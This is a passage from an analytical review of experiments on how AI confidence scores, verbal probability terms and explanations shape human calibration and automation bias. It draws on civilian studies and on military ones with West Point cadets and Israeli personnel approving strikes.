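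The two studies differ in all these ways, so they can't show how much each difference matters. A cleaner test would be to give the Canadian analysts the survey, or to have a manager review the officers' answers. The baseline probably depends on the setting. A commander reading a staff estimate that several people have argued over for a week is closer to the Canadian case, while one with 90 seconds to approve a strike is probably closer to the survey, though with better knowledge of the subject.

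The effect of a machine's confidence score therefore depends partly on how well its users already judge uncertainty. A well-calibrated score of 70% would usefully lower the confidence of an officer who would otherwise have felt 90% sure, but an overconfident score could make a properly cautious staff too confident.

### More information, more confidence

Headquarters usually respond to doubt by asking for more information. Two old experiments suggest that this can raise confidence without improving accuracy.

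In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp had 32 people, from psychology students to practising clinical psychologists, read a case file on a real man in four parts, each covering a later period of his life. After each part they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his personality and behaviour, and said how confident they were. Between the first part and the last, average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while accuracy rose from 26% to 28%. Each question had five options, so guessing would have scored 20%.

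The psychologist Paul Slovic described the other experiment in a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. Eight expert horse-race handicappers looked at a list of 88 facts about a horse, such as its recent finishes and its jockey's record, and each chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts he would most want. They then predicted the results of 40 disguised past races four times, starting with five of their chosen facts and working up to 40. According to the CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter on intelligence analysis, their confidence matched their accuracy with five facts. With 40, their average accuracy was the same but they were much more confident. Two of the eight became more accurate, three became less accurate and three stayed about the same.

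With more facts, the handicappers also more often ranked the same race differently when they saw it again, Slovic reports in a talk excerpted in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020).

The accuracy result is less surprising than it sounds, because each handicapper had already picked his five best facts and so judged the other 35 less useful. The rise in confidence is harder to justify, since he seems to have treated those weaker facts as substantial support. Eight handicappers is also a very small sample. Oskamp's judges were hardly better than chance to begin with, so they may have had no sound method for using more of the file.

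The CIA chapter gives a good rule for when the finding should apply. New information helps if it corrects a fact the conclusion depends on or changes the analyst's view of which facts matter. It does little if it only adds detail to a picture the analyst already has. More data should help an analyst judge a division's combat readiness, because analysts broadly agree on what to count. It may not help the analyst work out what a foreign leader intends, because the answer depends heavily on assumptions the analyst may not notice.

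Commanders face both kinds of question. A second sensor pass may correct a crucial fact by showing that a "launcher" is a crane, while forty more icons on a map may only make an existing theory about the enemy's plan feel better supported. The gap between confidence and accuracy is not inevitable. As events unfolded in the Good Judgment Project, both rose at about the same rate, perhaps because news that arrived closer to an event was more informative. Nobody appears to have repeated Slovic's design with commanders and military reports, though the experiment would be fairly cheap.

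### Putting doubt into words

Most military estimates reach a commander in words. In March 1951, an American National Intelligence Estimate described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls telling a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

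A similar misunderstanding occurred ten years later, over the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. The general who wrote the Joint Chiefs' review of the plan thought it had about a 30% chance of working, but he wrote that it had "a fair chance of success". President Kennedy found that encouraging.

Kent proposed a short table of phrases with fixed odds. Colleagues he called "poets" objected that it gave language a false precision. David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, then asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put numbers on 41 expressions. Only 16 expressions met his standard for consensus, which was that at least 70% of respondents came within ten points of the most common answer. Among the analysts, 90% agreed on "probably" but only 49% on "serious possibility".

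American agencies now use a seven-band scale set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually called ICD 203.

| Expression | Kent's table | Wark's respondents | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 80–100% | 95–99% |
| Probable or likely | 63–87% | 60–80% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 10–30% | 20–45% |

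An official scale works only if readers know it and use it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested several ways of presenting the ICD 203 terms to 924 people online. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the word in the text, as in "likely (55–80%)". This is easy to do and safer than relying on readers to check a glossary.

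Standard terms for probability don't make the judgements better. Friedman had some officials answer with terms from an official American scale instead of percentages, and they were still overconfident. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Using percentages makes overconfidence easier to detect but doesn't eliminate it.

ICD 203 also distinguishes *likelihood*, which is how probable an event is, from *confidence*, which is how good the basis for that judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not put both in the same sentence. A note from the National Intelligence University (NIU) gives the example of an analyst who judges an invasion tomorrow to be probable, with moderate confidence, as a sensible pairing. It calls "almost certainly" with low confidence nonsensical. That seems right for predicting an invasion, which takes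 strong evidence. It is less obvious for predicting that there won't be one, because invasions are rare and an analyst with hardly any sources could safely make that forecast.

The confidence score that a detector attaches to an image is what ICD 203 calls a likelihood. A staff officer who sees "launcher, 0.94" and briefs it as "high confidence" has turned that likelihood into a claim about the quality of the evidence, even though the evidence may be a single blurred frame.

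## Experiments on showing people a machine's confidence

An officer who feels 90% sure but is right 57% of the time could benefit from working with a well-calibrated machine, but only if its confidence score changes what the officer thinks or does. Researchers have tested whether scores do this, mostly on civilians recruited and paid online. In the usual experiment, participants answer a question, see an AI's answer with a confidence score or label, and may then change their own answer. The questions involve things like logic puzzles, strangers' incomes and city photographs, and the "AI" is often a script with deliberate errors.

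Showing people a confidence score usually affects how often they adopt the AI's answer. It affects their own confidence less consistently, and whether it makes them more accurate depends heavily on how the researchers built the score.

### Do people follow the score?

Many people use a score roughly as its designers intend. In an early experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that participants chose the AI's prediction more often when they could see its confidence (*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, 2020). The increase came from scores above 80%. When the score was below 60%, participants seemed to trust the AI less than when they saw no score. High scores also led participants to let the AI decide before they knew its prediction.

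People who do badly at a task may make less use of an algorithm's stated confidence, even though they need it more. Respondents in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) did a national security task with advice from an algorithm described as having high or low confidence. Those who had done best in a practice round changed their answers about 20% of the time after high-confidence advice and 16% of the time after low-confidence advice. Those who had done badly in practice changed their answers about equally often either way. The description also mattered less to people with little trust in AI generally.

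Showing a model's uncertainty can also make people more likely to agree with the model. Participants in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020) saw a model's prediction either alone or with a curve showing the probability the model assigned to each possible value. They agreed with the model more when they saw the curve, whether it was narrow or wide. A wide curve means that the prediction is uncertain, so it should have made people less willing to accept it. Perhaps they took any such display as a sign of careful work.

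In the quiz tournament described earlier, the confidence scores appeared to matter little. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons teams gave when they revised an answer with AI help. According to Gor and colleagues, teams cited the AI's confidence score in only 2.2% of these decisions, and were right in 52.3% of those. They followed agreement between AI systems in 54.8% of decisions and their own knowledge in 35.0%, with far better results. This method misses any influence that players did not mention aloud. The teams did have good reason to be wary of the scores, because different people had built the AI systems and their scores were not comparable. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

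When one of a team's two AI systems repeated the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available correct answer 64.5% of the time. Clausewitz described the same mistake in inexperienced officers, who are convinced when one false report supports another.

### Right and wrong labels

If people follow confidence scores, they should answer less accurately when the scores are unreliable. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's suggestion labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and gave a final answer. The suggestions were scripted to be correct on ten of the puzzles (50%), compared with the 26% that people had scored unaided in a pilot study. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with "calibrated" labels and by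 2 points on puzzles with "miscalibrated" ones.

The comparison uses "calibrated" in an unusual sense, so it is not a straightforward measure of what calibration is worth. A label counted as calibrated if it was high and the AI's suggestion was right, or if it was low and the suggestion was wrong. Eight puzzles met this definition, seven had the reverse pairing, and five had the middle label. On the eight calibrated puzzles, a person could have judged every suggestion correctly just by accepting those labelled high-confidence and refusing those labelled low-confidence.

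Calibration ordinarily describes a set of outputs, not a single one. If eight of ten vehicles marked "tank, 80%" are tanks, the scores are well calibrated. But if 80% counts as high confidence, the experiment's definition would class the scores for the other two vehicles as miscalibrated. Even the best possible detector is sometimes wrong at high confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues measured automation bias with an index that compares how often people gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion with how often they kept it. The index was 0.14 for calibrated labels and 0.46 for miscalibrated ones. It was also 0.14 for low-confidence labels and 0.46 for high-confidence ones. These are the same cases, because a wrong suggestion counts as calibrated if its label is low and miscalibrated if its label is high. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people follow labels, whether that helps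 or harms them, but it doesn't estimate how much an army would gain by calibrating its software. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

The low label had the larger effect. A similar index, for people who started with a wrong answer and rejected a correct suggestion, was 0.53 under the high label and 5.96 under the low one. A detector whose confidence scores are too low could lead analysts to discard many correct detections, though discussions of confidence scores in war mostly concern false certainty.

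*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a simulation that uses calibration in its ordinary sense. For each question, a program draws a score at random between 50% and 95%, then makes the AI's answer correct with that probability. To simulate an overconfident assistant, the program shows the same score but makes the answer correct with a lower probability, drawn between 50% and the score. Under the formula used, the overconfident assistant's answers shown at 95% are right 80% of the time on average.

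In an older experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) also tested calibration in roughly this sense. Their paper, *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, describes how 126 people judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence score was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. After ten practice photographs, participants classified 30 more without learning whether they were right. In the table, "misuse" means taking the AI's wrong advice, and "disuse" means rejecting its right advice. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which 126 other people received a warning and feedback during practice.

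| | Average score 60% | Average score 70% | Average score 80% | Average score 80%, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse rate | 30% | 28% | 41% | 32% |
| Disuse rate | 83% | 73% | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

When the AI's confidence scores were just ten points too high or too low, people lost about 40% of the benefit of having the AI. Few people noticed the error. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and most thought its scores were about right.

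In the warning, participants were told that their AI was overconfident and what that meant. They also found out after each practice photograph whether their answer had been right. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, and participants accepted less of the AI's wrong advice. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, and their accuracy improved no more than it had without the warning. They trusted the AI's answers less, although these were as accurate as before. A two-minute warning helped in the NATO survey because almost everyone was too sure of everything, but general caution is less useful when someone has to decide which advice to accept.

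### Learning to discount a score

Ten practice photographs may have been too few. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds each, with immediate feedback. In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They then judged whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the score could help them judge. The AI was right half the time.

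The group with an overconfident AI judged correctly in 55% of the first ten rounds and 87% of the last ten. The group with a standard AI improved from 62% to 86%, and the group with an underconfident AI improved from 62% to 88%. The improvement took about nine minutes.

A fourth group had an AI that was more often right when its score was low. The group's average accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Non-learners were people who did not get above 60% in the last 20 rounds. An enemy could produce a reversed scale like this one. For example, decoys that closely match a detector's training pictures might score higher than real launchers under camouflage nets.

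The researchers explain the learning with a model based on log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and taking the logarithm gives a scale on which 50% is zero, higher probabilities are positive and lower ones are negative. If *c* is the score on the screen and *v* is the probability that a person privately gives to the AI being right, the model is

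log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

The number *b* is the person's baseline trust, which raises or lowers their belief at every score. The number *w* is their sensitivity to the score. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value. If *w* is 0, they ignore the score, and if *w* is negative, their belief falls as the score rises.

After each round, the person compares *v* with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference is the prediction error. Baseline trust changes by this error multiplied by a fraction called a learning rate. Sensitivity changes by the error multiplied by a different fraction and by the log-odds of the score.

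Suppose someone in the overconfident group starts with *b* = 0.62 and *w* = 0.5 and sees a score of 90%. The person gives the AI an 85% chance of being right. The AI is wrong, so the prediction error is −0.85. With the average learning rates for that group, *b* falls to 0.23 and *w* to 0.41. The next time the score is 90%, the person gives the AI a 75% chance of being right, down from 85%.

The next table applies the model to the overconfident AI, using participants' average values of *b* and *w* at the start and after 50 rounds. The last column is derived from the formula that generated the scores.

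| Score shown | Belief at the start | Belief after 50 rounds | How often the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 32% | 1% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 26% |
| 80% | 83% | 88% | 95% |

Participants started out trusting the AI slightly more than its own scores warranted, even when those scores were already inflated. By the end, their trust was much closer to the AI's actual accuracy. But the table also shows that the problem was easy. Nearly every answer with a score of 80% or more was right and most others were wrong, so people only had to find a cut-off between 70% and 80%. Li and Steyvers calculate that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. In the tests described earlier, when thick cloud covered the satellite images, right and wrong labels often had similarly high scores, so there was no such cut-off for people to learn through practice.

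In this model, people also need to see an outcome to learn, because without one there is no prediction error and *b* and *w* don't change. After a strike, staff may never find out whether the burnt vehicle was a launcher. If they learn the truth about one strike in ten, they need 500 strikes to see the 50 outcomes that participants saw in nine minutes, and the supplier may have changed the machine's model by then. The feedback is also selective. Few people go back to check the vehicles that an analyst rejected, so an analyst who wrongly distrusts low scores has little chance of finding out. Li and Steyvers expect late or missing feedback to make learning harder, but they didn't test this.

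*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) reports a small experiment on delayed outcomes, in which 26 video-game players commanded a carrier group in a simulated naval battle. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI advised how many aircraft to send on the attack and another advised how many to keep for defence. After a bad result, players often failed to identify the decisions that had caused it and tended to blame one of the two advisers. Their later changes of plan had little to do with what had gone wrong.

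Half the players saw confidence scores, but the analysis combined them with those who did not, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the scores. The scores also measured how strongly each AI preferred its recommended move, not how likely the move was to succeed. The game is useful here mainly because, unlike the dots task, it resembles command in that several sources of advice contribute to one result, which comes late. A commander whose strike fails may not know whether the cause was the detector, the location, the weapon or the timing.

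### Catching the machine's confidence

The experiments described so far all concern how far people trust the machine, but its confidence scores can also affect how sure people are of themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to guess whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, education and occupation. Participants judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was almost perfectly calibrated on average. Participants working alone were right about 64% of the time.

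In the middle stage, participants stated their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's view of each case. Their confidence still moved towards 80%, presumably because of the scores they had seen on earlier cases. Some of the change remained in the last stage, when participants worked without the AI. Their accuracy did not change. Before the AI was introduced, more confident people had been slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17), but afterwards this relationship almost disappeared.

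During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were more confident than their accuracy warranted but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made them more overconfident. Another 25 were more confident than the AI, and for them, moving towards 80% was an improvement. The AI's scores matched its own accuracy well but were too high for the participants, who were right 64% of the time.

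Feedback weakened the effect. Among participants who learned after each case whether they had been right, confidence in the last stage was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. How people worked with the AI made no detectable difference, and even those who only watched it decide were affected. The average changes were modest, and practice may explain part of them, because no group judged the middle 40 cases without an AI.

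Some participants also made a final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Their average confidence in these decisions was about 3 points from the AI's, compared with 8 for their first answers. This is reasonable, since someone who adopts an answer from a system that is right 80% of the time should be about 80% sure of it. It becomes a problem when people carry that confidence over to their own judgements. In this group, those whose own confidence was worse calibrated tended to reject more of the AI's correct answers. An accurate confidence score could therefore make users too sure of themselves and so less reliant on the AI, although a correlation can't establish this.

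A later experiment, reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), found a smaller effect from one case to the next. Participants rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7, averaging about 5.9 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. They were also slightly more confident when the AI's advice was correct. They seem to have treated its certainty as one piece of evidence among others, as a designer would want.

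*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) had participants decide whether to grant parole. They were about as confident alone (16.60 on the study's scale) as with an AI's advice (16.36), and the difference was well within chance.

### Confidence without a score

An AI's answer can make people too sure even without a confidence score, so hiding the scores would not solve the problem. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could consult it.

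Another of the five experiments, with 812 people, also measured confidence. With AI available, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. This is a clear case of induced overconfidence, and it occurred without a confidence score. However, the result depended on an AI chosen for its errors, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what would happen with a system that is usually right.

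Financial incentives helped somewhat. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they consulted the AI less often and got 17% right instead of 10%, but their confidence remained high, at 73.5. In a later experiment, the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, and the share who declined to answer with AI available rose from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues found much the same pattern when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it would on a commander's screen.

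Designers often add an explanation so that people can check the AI's reasoning. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this by revealing the AI's help in stages. Their 27 participants had to work out the missing panel of a visual pattern. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% and left confidence about the same. Seeing its explanation then raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, but accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

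Other recent work has found similar results. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people used an AI's predictions and explanations to label news articles. Their confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 out of 7, but their agreement with the reference labels stayed at around 50%. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review, describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

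Explanations can help when people are able to check them. Cohen and colleagues also gave 80 people verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test. Those who saw a language model's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. People with explanations also did better than the model alone, which got 60% right. A reader can find the faulty step in a verbal argument, but may struggle to compare a fluent account of a visual pattern with the pattern itself. By that reasoning, a written case for why an enemy brigade will move should be easier to check than one for why a blurred shape is a tank.

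### When scores made people more accurate

Some experiments found that confidence scores improved people's decisions. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues from the US Army's research laboratory and the University of Texas at Dallas asked 445 online participants to make predictions about people from short descriptions, such as whether a student would pass a class. Participants who saw the AI's prediction with its uncertainty were more accurate than those who saw the prediction alone, and their own confidence was a better guide to when they were right. In a second experiment, several ways of drawing the uncertainty worked about equally well, so an army may not need to spend much effort choosing a graphic.

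The uncertainty information shown to participants was unusually good, however. The researchers knew the right answers and used them to check its quality beforehand. They write that their method would be "reckless and naive" without that knowledge. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right. The result shows what a reliable score can do under good conditions, and a headquarters would have to create those conditions itself.

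*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six kinds of support for people choosing meals for diabetes, with 18 participants for each kind. Those who saw confidence levels made more accurate choices (p = 0.004) but did not report more trust in the AI. Each participant considered every question three times, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with the extra support, so some of the improvement may come from having another chance to think.

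The same experiment shows how many errors better signals might prevent. Participants first saw the AI's answer alone, before any extra support appeared. In the 203 cases where the participant had been right and the AI was wrong, the participant switched to the wrong answer 94 times (46%).

In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, showing people the AI's probabilities did not significantly improve their accuracy. On visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer got 60.5% right, the highest score among the groups with AI support but not reliably different from the others. On the law school questions they got 47.0% right, slightly less than people who saw only the AI's answer. With 20 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

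The probabilities on the visual puzzles contained useful information that people failed to use. Taking the AI's top answer when it was far enough ahead of its second choice, and keeping the participant's answer otherwise, would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The researchers worked out this rule after the experiment, so it might do less well on new puzzles, but the result suggests that a good score can be wasted if each user has to decide what to do with it. Participants still liked the probabilities, and rated their trust in them at an average of 4.54 out of 5.

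### When a score induces overconfidence and when it corrects it

A machine's confidence score applies only to its own answers, but even an accurate score can make people overconfident in theirs. Suppose an analyst who is right 60% of the time works with a detector that shows 85% confidence and is right 85% of the time. After getting used to seeing 85%, the analyst may start to feel 80% sure of labels made without the detector.

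An inflated score is worse because even an analyst who follows the machine ends up overconfident. If the detector shows 85% but is right 65% of the time, an analyst who adopts both its label and its confidence is overconfident by 20 points. The experiment with city photographs suggests that most people wouldn't notice the inflation without help, but the one with dots suggests that they could learn to correct for it if they got quick feedback and the scores were still generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

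A confidence score can reduce overconfidence when it is lower than the user's own confidence and more accurate. This could apply to many of the officials in the NATO survey. But low scores also lead people to reject good advice, so a designer can't make a system safe simply by having it show low scores.

These findings apply more directly to an analyst at a screen than to a commander. In the experiments on answers and labels, the researchers knew the correct answer to every question, whereas a recommended course of action may never be proved right or wrong. The advice was also usually wrong between 20% and 50% of the time, so people could see its errors early. An analyst whose detector makes one mistake in a hundred could go weeks without seeing one. On the other hand, most participants worked alone on unfamiliar tasks, while a commander has experience and a staff to question. The quiz teams,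 who knew their subject and could talk to one another, seldom gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

The experiments also put little penalty on caution. In the film questions, participants lost nothing by answering "I don't know" and at most ten cents by answering wrongly, yet those with an AI still seldom declined to answer. Higher stakes made those participants slightly more careful and might do the same for a commander. But declining to identify an approaching aircraft is also a decision, and if the aircraft is hostile, that decision could lead to the loss of a ship.

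## Experiments with cadets, soldiers and officers

Researchers have run few controlled experiments on how military personnel use advice from a machine, and most of these did not show a confidence score for each case. Instead, the researchers varied who gave the advice, how much testing the adviser had supposedly had, or whether a label appeared on the screen. The results appear to conflict. American cadets seldom followed bad advice from an algorithm, Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when software recommended them, and Australian trainee officers made much the same decisions with an AI's labels as without them.

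### Cadets and aircraft at West Point

In May 2025 Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin tested cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. The director of a compulsory course in international relations emailed 529 cadets, offering a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points, and 236 (45%) completed the survey. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares these cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. To match the cadets, the researchers used only civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

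All respondents had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback after each, then ten test rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer. After answering, respondents usually saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their minds. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

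Their main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, because respondents could check that advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages in the second row understate how often wrong advice misled participants, because the totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers also modelled only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and views of AI. The estimated chance of following that advice was 8.3% for cadets (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). On either measure, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to be misled.

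One likely reason is that the cadets were much better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52% (guessing would score about 50%). A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, but one who can see that the wing tips are wrong has good reason to refuse it. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill poorly. Luck alone would produce most of the spread in the civilians' scores even if they all had the same ability. The adjustment may therefore not remove all of the cadets' advantage in skill from the comparison.

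The researchers suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI explains why the cadets' results differed from the civilians', though they acknowledge they can't prove it. Their data offer only mixed support. Cadets did know more about AI, but in the model a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The difference could also arise because West Point selects its students, or because cadets expect to use such systems in combat and so take the exercise more seriously. The civilians also answered before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers reply that an aircraft's tail is no easier to recognise in 2025 than it was in 2022, but people's readiness to believe an algorithm may have changed in that time. Training a randomly chosen half of a new class and then testing everyone would be a better test of the training's effect than comparing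 cadets with civilians.

### Did the cadets really reject good advice?

The figure of about 45% for both groups is doubtful evidence that soldiers and civilians are equally prone to algorithm aversion. Because the researchers randomised the advice, cadets should have received correct advice in about half of the 516 rounds, or 258. They are counted as rejecting it in 229 rounds, which would be an implausibly high 89% of the times they received it.

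The coding probably explains this. The analysis counts respondents as following advice only if they switched to it, so a cadet who correctly answered "hostile" and kept that answer after reading that the AI agreed seems to count as having rejected the AI's advice.

The cadets may have separated good advice from bad much better than the published figures suggest. For a rough calculation, suppose their first answers in these rounds were right 77% of the time, as they had been in practice. They would already have agreed with the AI in 199 of the 258 rounds with correct advice, leaving 59 in which they could have switched to the right answer. They did so in 29, or about half. Wrong advice would have contradicted a right answer in another 199 rounds, and they switched to the wrong answer in 20 of those, or 10%. On these assumptions, the cadets accepted good advice about five times as readily as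 bad. The time limit probably made their first answers somewhat worse than in practice, so the true numbers will differ.

The researchers acknowledge that respondents may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves, not because they distrusted the machine. The advice also may not have deserved more trust. It was right about half the time, which is no better than chance and worse than a cadet who is right 77% of the time unaided. Respondents could not have known this, because feedback stopped after the practice rounds, but it makes "aversion" a doubtful name for what they did.

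The design also tests only one of the two errors in automation bias, acting on a wrong recommendation. It does not test whether people fail to act when the system gives no alert. An analyst whose detector hides everything scored below 0.5 may make this second error many times a day without anyone noticing.

### "High confidence" as a reputation

The survey also varied the adviser's reputation but did not give a score for each aircraft. Respondents read that a "high-confidence" adviser had completed extensive testing and training, while a "low-confidence" one was still undergoing them.

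Cadets switched more often after high-confidence advice (8.5%) than after low-confidence advice (4.6%), while civilians switched about equally often after both (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets (6.5% and 6.1%). These percentages seem to be shares of all the rounds with advice, since each pair adds up to roughly the group's overall rate of switching (14% for cadets and 23% for civilians). If so, cadets switched in about 17% of the rounds with a high-confidence adviser and about 9% of those with a low-confidence one.

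*What is Human in Judgment?* treats the cadets' greater reliance on the "well-tested" adviser as a sign of good calibration. Their reliance was reasonable given what they had read, but it gained them nothing, because the researchers had randomised both advisers' answers and neither was right more often. An army whose supplier exaggerated its testing would see the same behaviour, with worse consequences. The result does suggest that officers will respond to evidence about a system's testing if they are given it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants calibration results to accompany the software.

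The civilians in this comparison came from an earlier survey of about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn analyse in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In that larger group, high-confidence wording did raise the rate of switching when the adviser was an AI, but only by 1.7 percentage points. Making the aircraft harder to identify raised it by 3.5 percentage points.

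Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what people knew about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index and found that people in the middle of it were the most likely to change their minds on an AI's advice. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, an officer who has taken one short course might be more likely to give way to an AI than one who has taken none.

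The curve combines switching after right and wrong advice, so only part of the reliance it shows was misplaced. The differences are also modest, and because people choose how much to learn about AI, they may partly reflect other traits. Still, the curve may help explain the cadets' caution, since their average score on a slightly different version of the index was 0.41, well past the middle of the public's range. The cadet study might have missed such an effect because it used a linear model.

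### Israeli personnel and strike approvals

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. Participants considered proposed strikes that could kill civilians, with intelligence from either the system or human intelligence officers. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a description of the project, calls it an experimental survey, so the interface was realistic but the decisions had no consequences.

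Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers. The difference was clearest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract does not give the size of the difference or mention confidence scores. The experiments it describes concern the source of a recommendation and the detail behind it, and a confidence score might have had a different effect from either.

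*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a post on a security blog, reprints the paper's abstract. A reader commented that the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data for each strike. The commenter also listed personal traits associated with approving more strikes, including vengefulness towards the adversary, and reported a link between technological literacy and how certain participants felt. A blog comment is weak evidence for these claims. If the comment is right about the design, however, participants saw the extra detail in a separate experiment with a different group of people, and differences between the two groups could explain some of the change.

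Participants may behave differently when they know that researchers are studying them, and this seems a serious concern. A participant who has one strike to consider, and who suspects that the study is about careless use of AI, has more reason to be careful than an officer considering the fortieth recommendation of a night shift.

### What comparing sources can and cannot rule out

Shereshevsky writes that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias. Approval was lower for the software than for the officers, which is fair evidence against the common claim that soldiers will defer to a machine because it is a machine.

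But whether officers rely too much on software depends on how accurate it is. Comparing how often they accept advice from software and from people doesn't measure that. For example, a headquarters might receive 100 strike recommendations, 60 sound and 40 mistaken, with no way for its officers to tell which are which. If they approve 90% when they think a colleague made the recommendations and 75% when they think software did, the comparison would show a 15-point aversion to software. But they would still approve 30 of the software's 40 mistakes. If a mistaken strike does nine times as much harm as a sound one does good, approving recommendations without further checks is justified only when more than 90% are sound, so the officers should have approved none of the software's.

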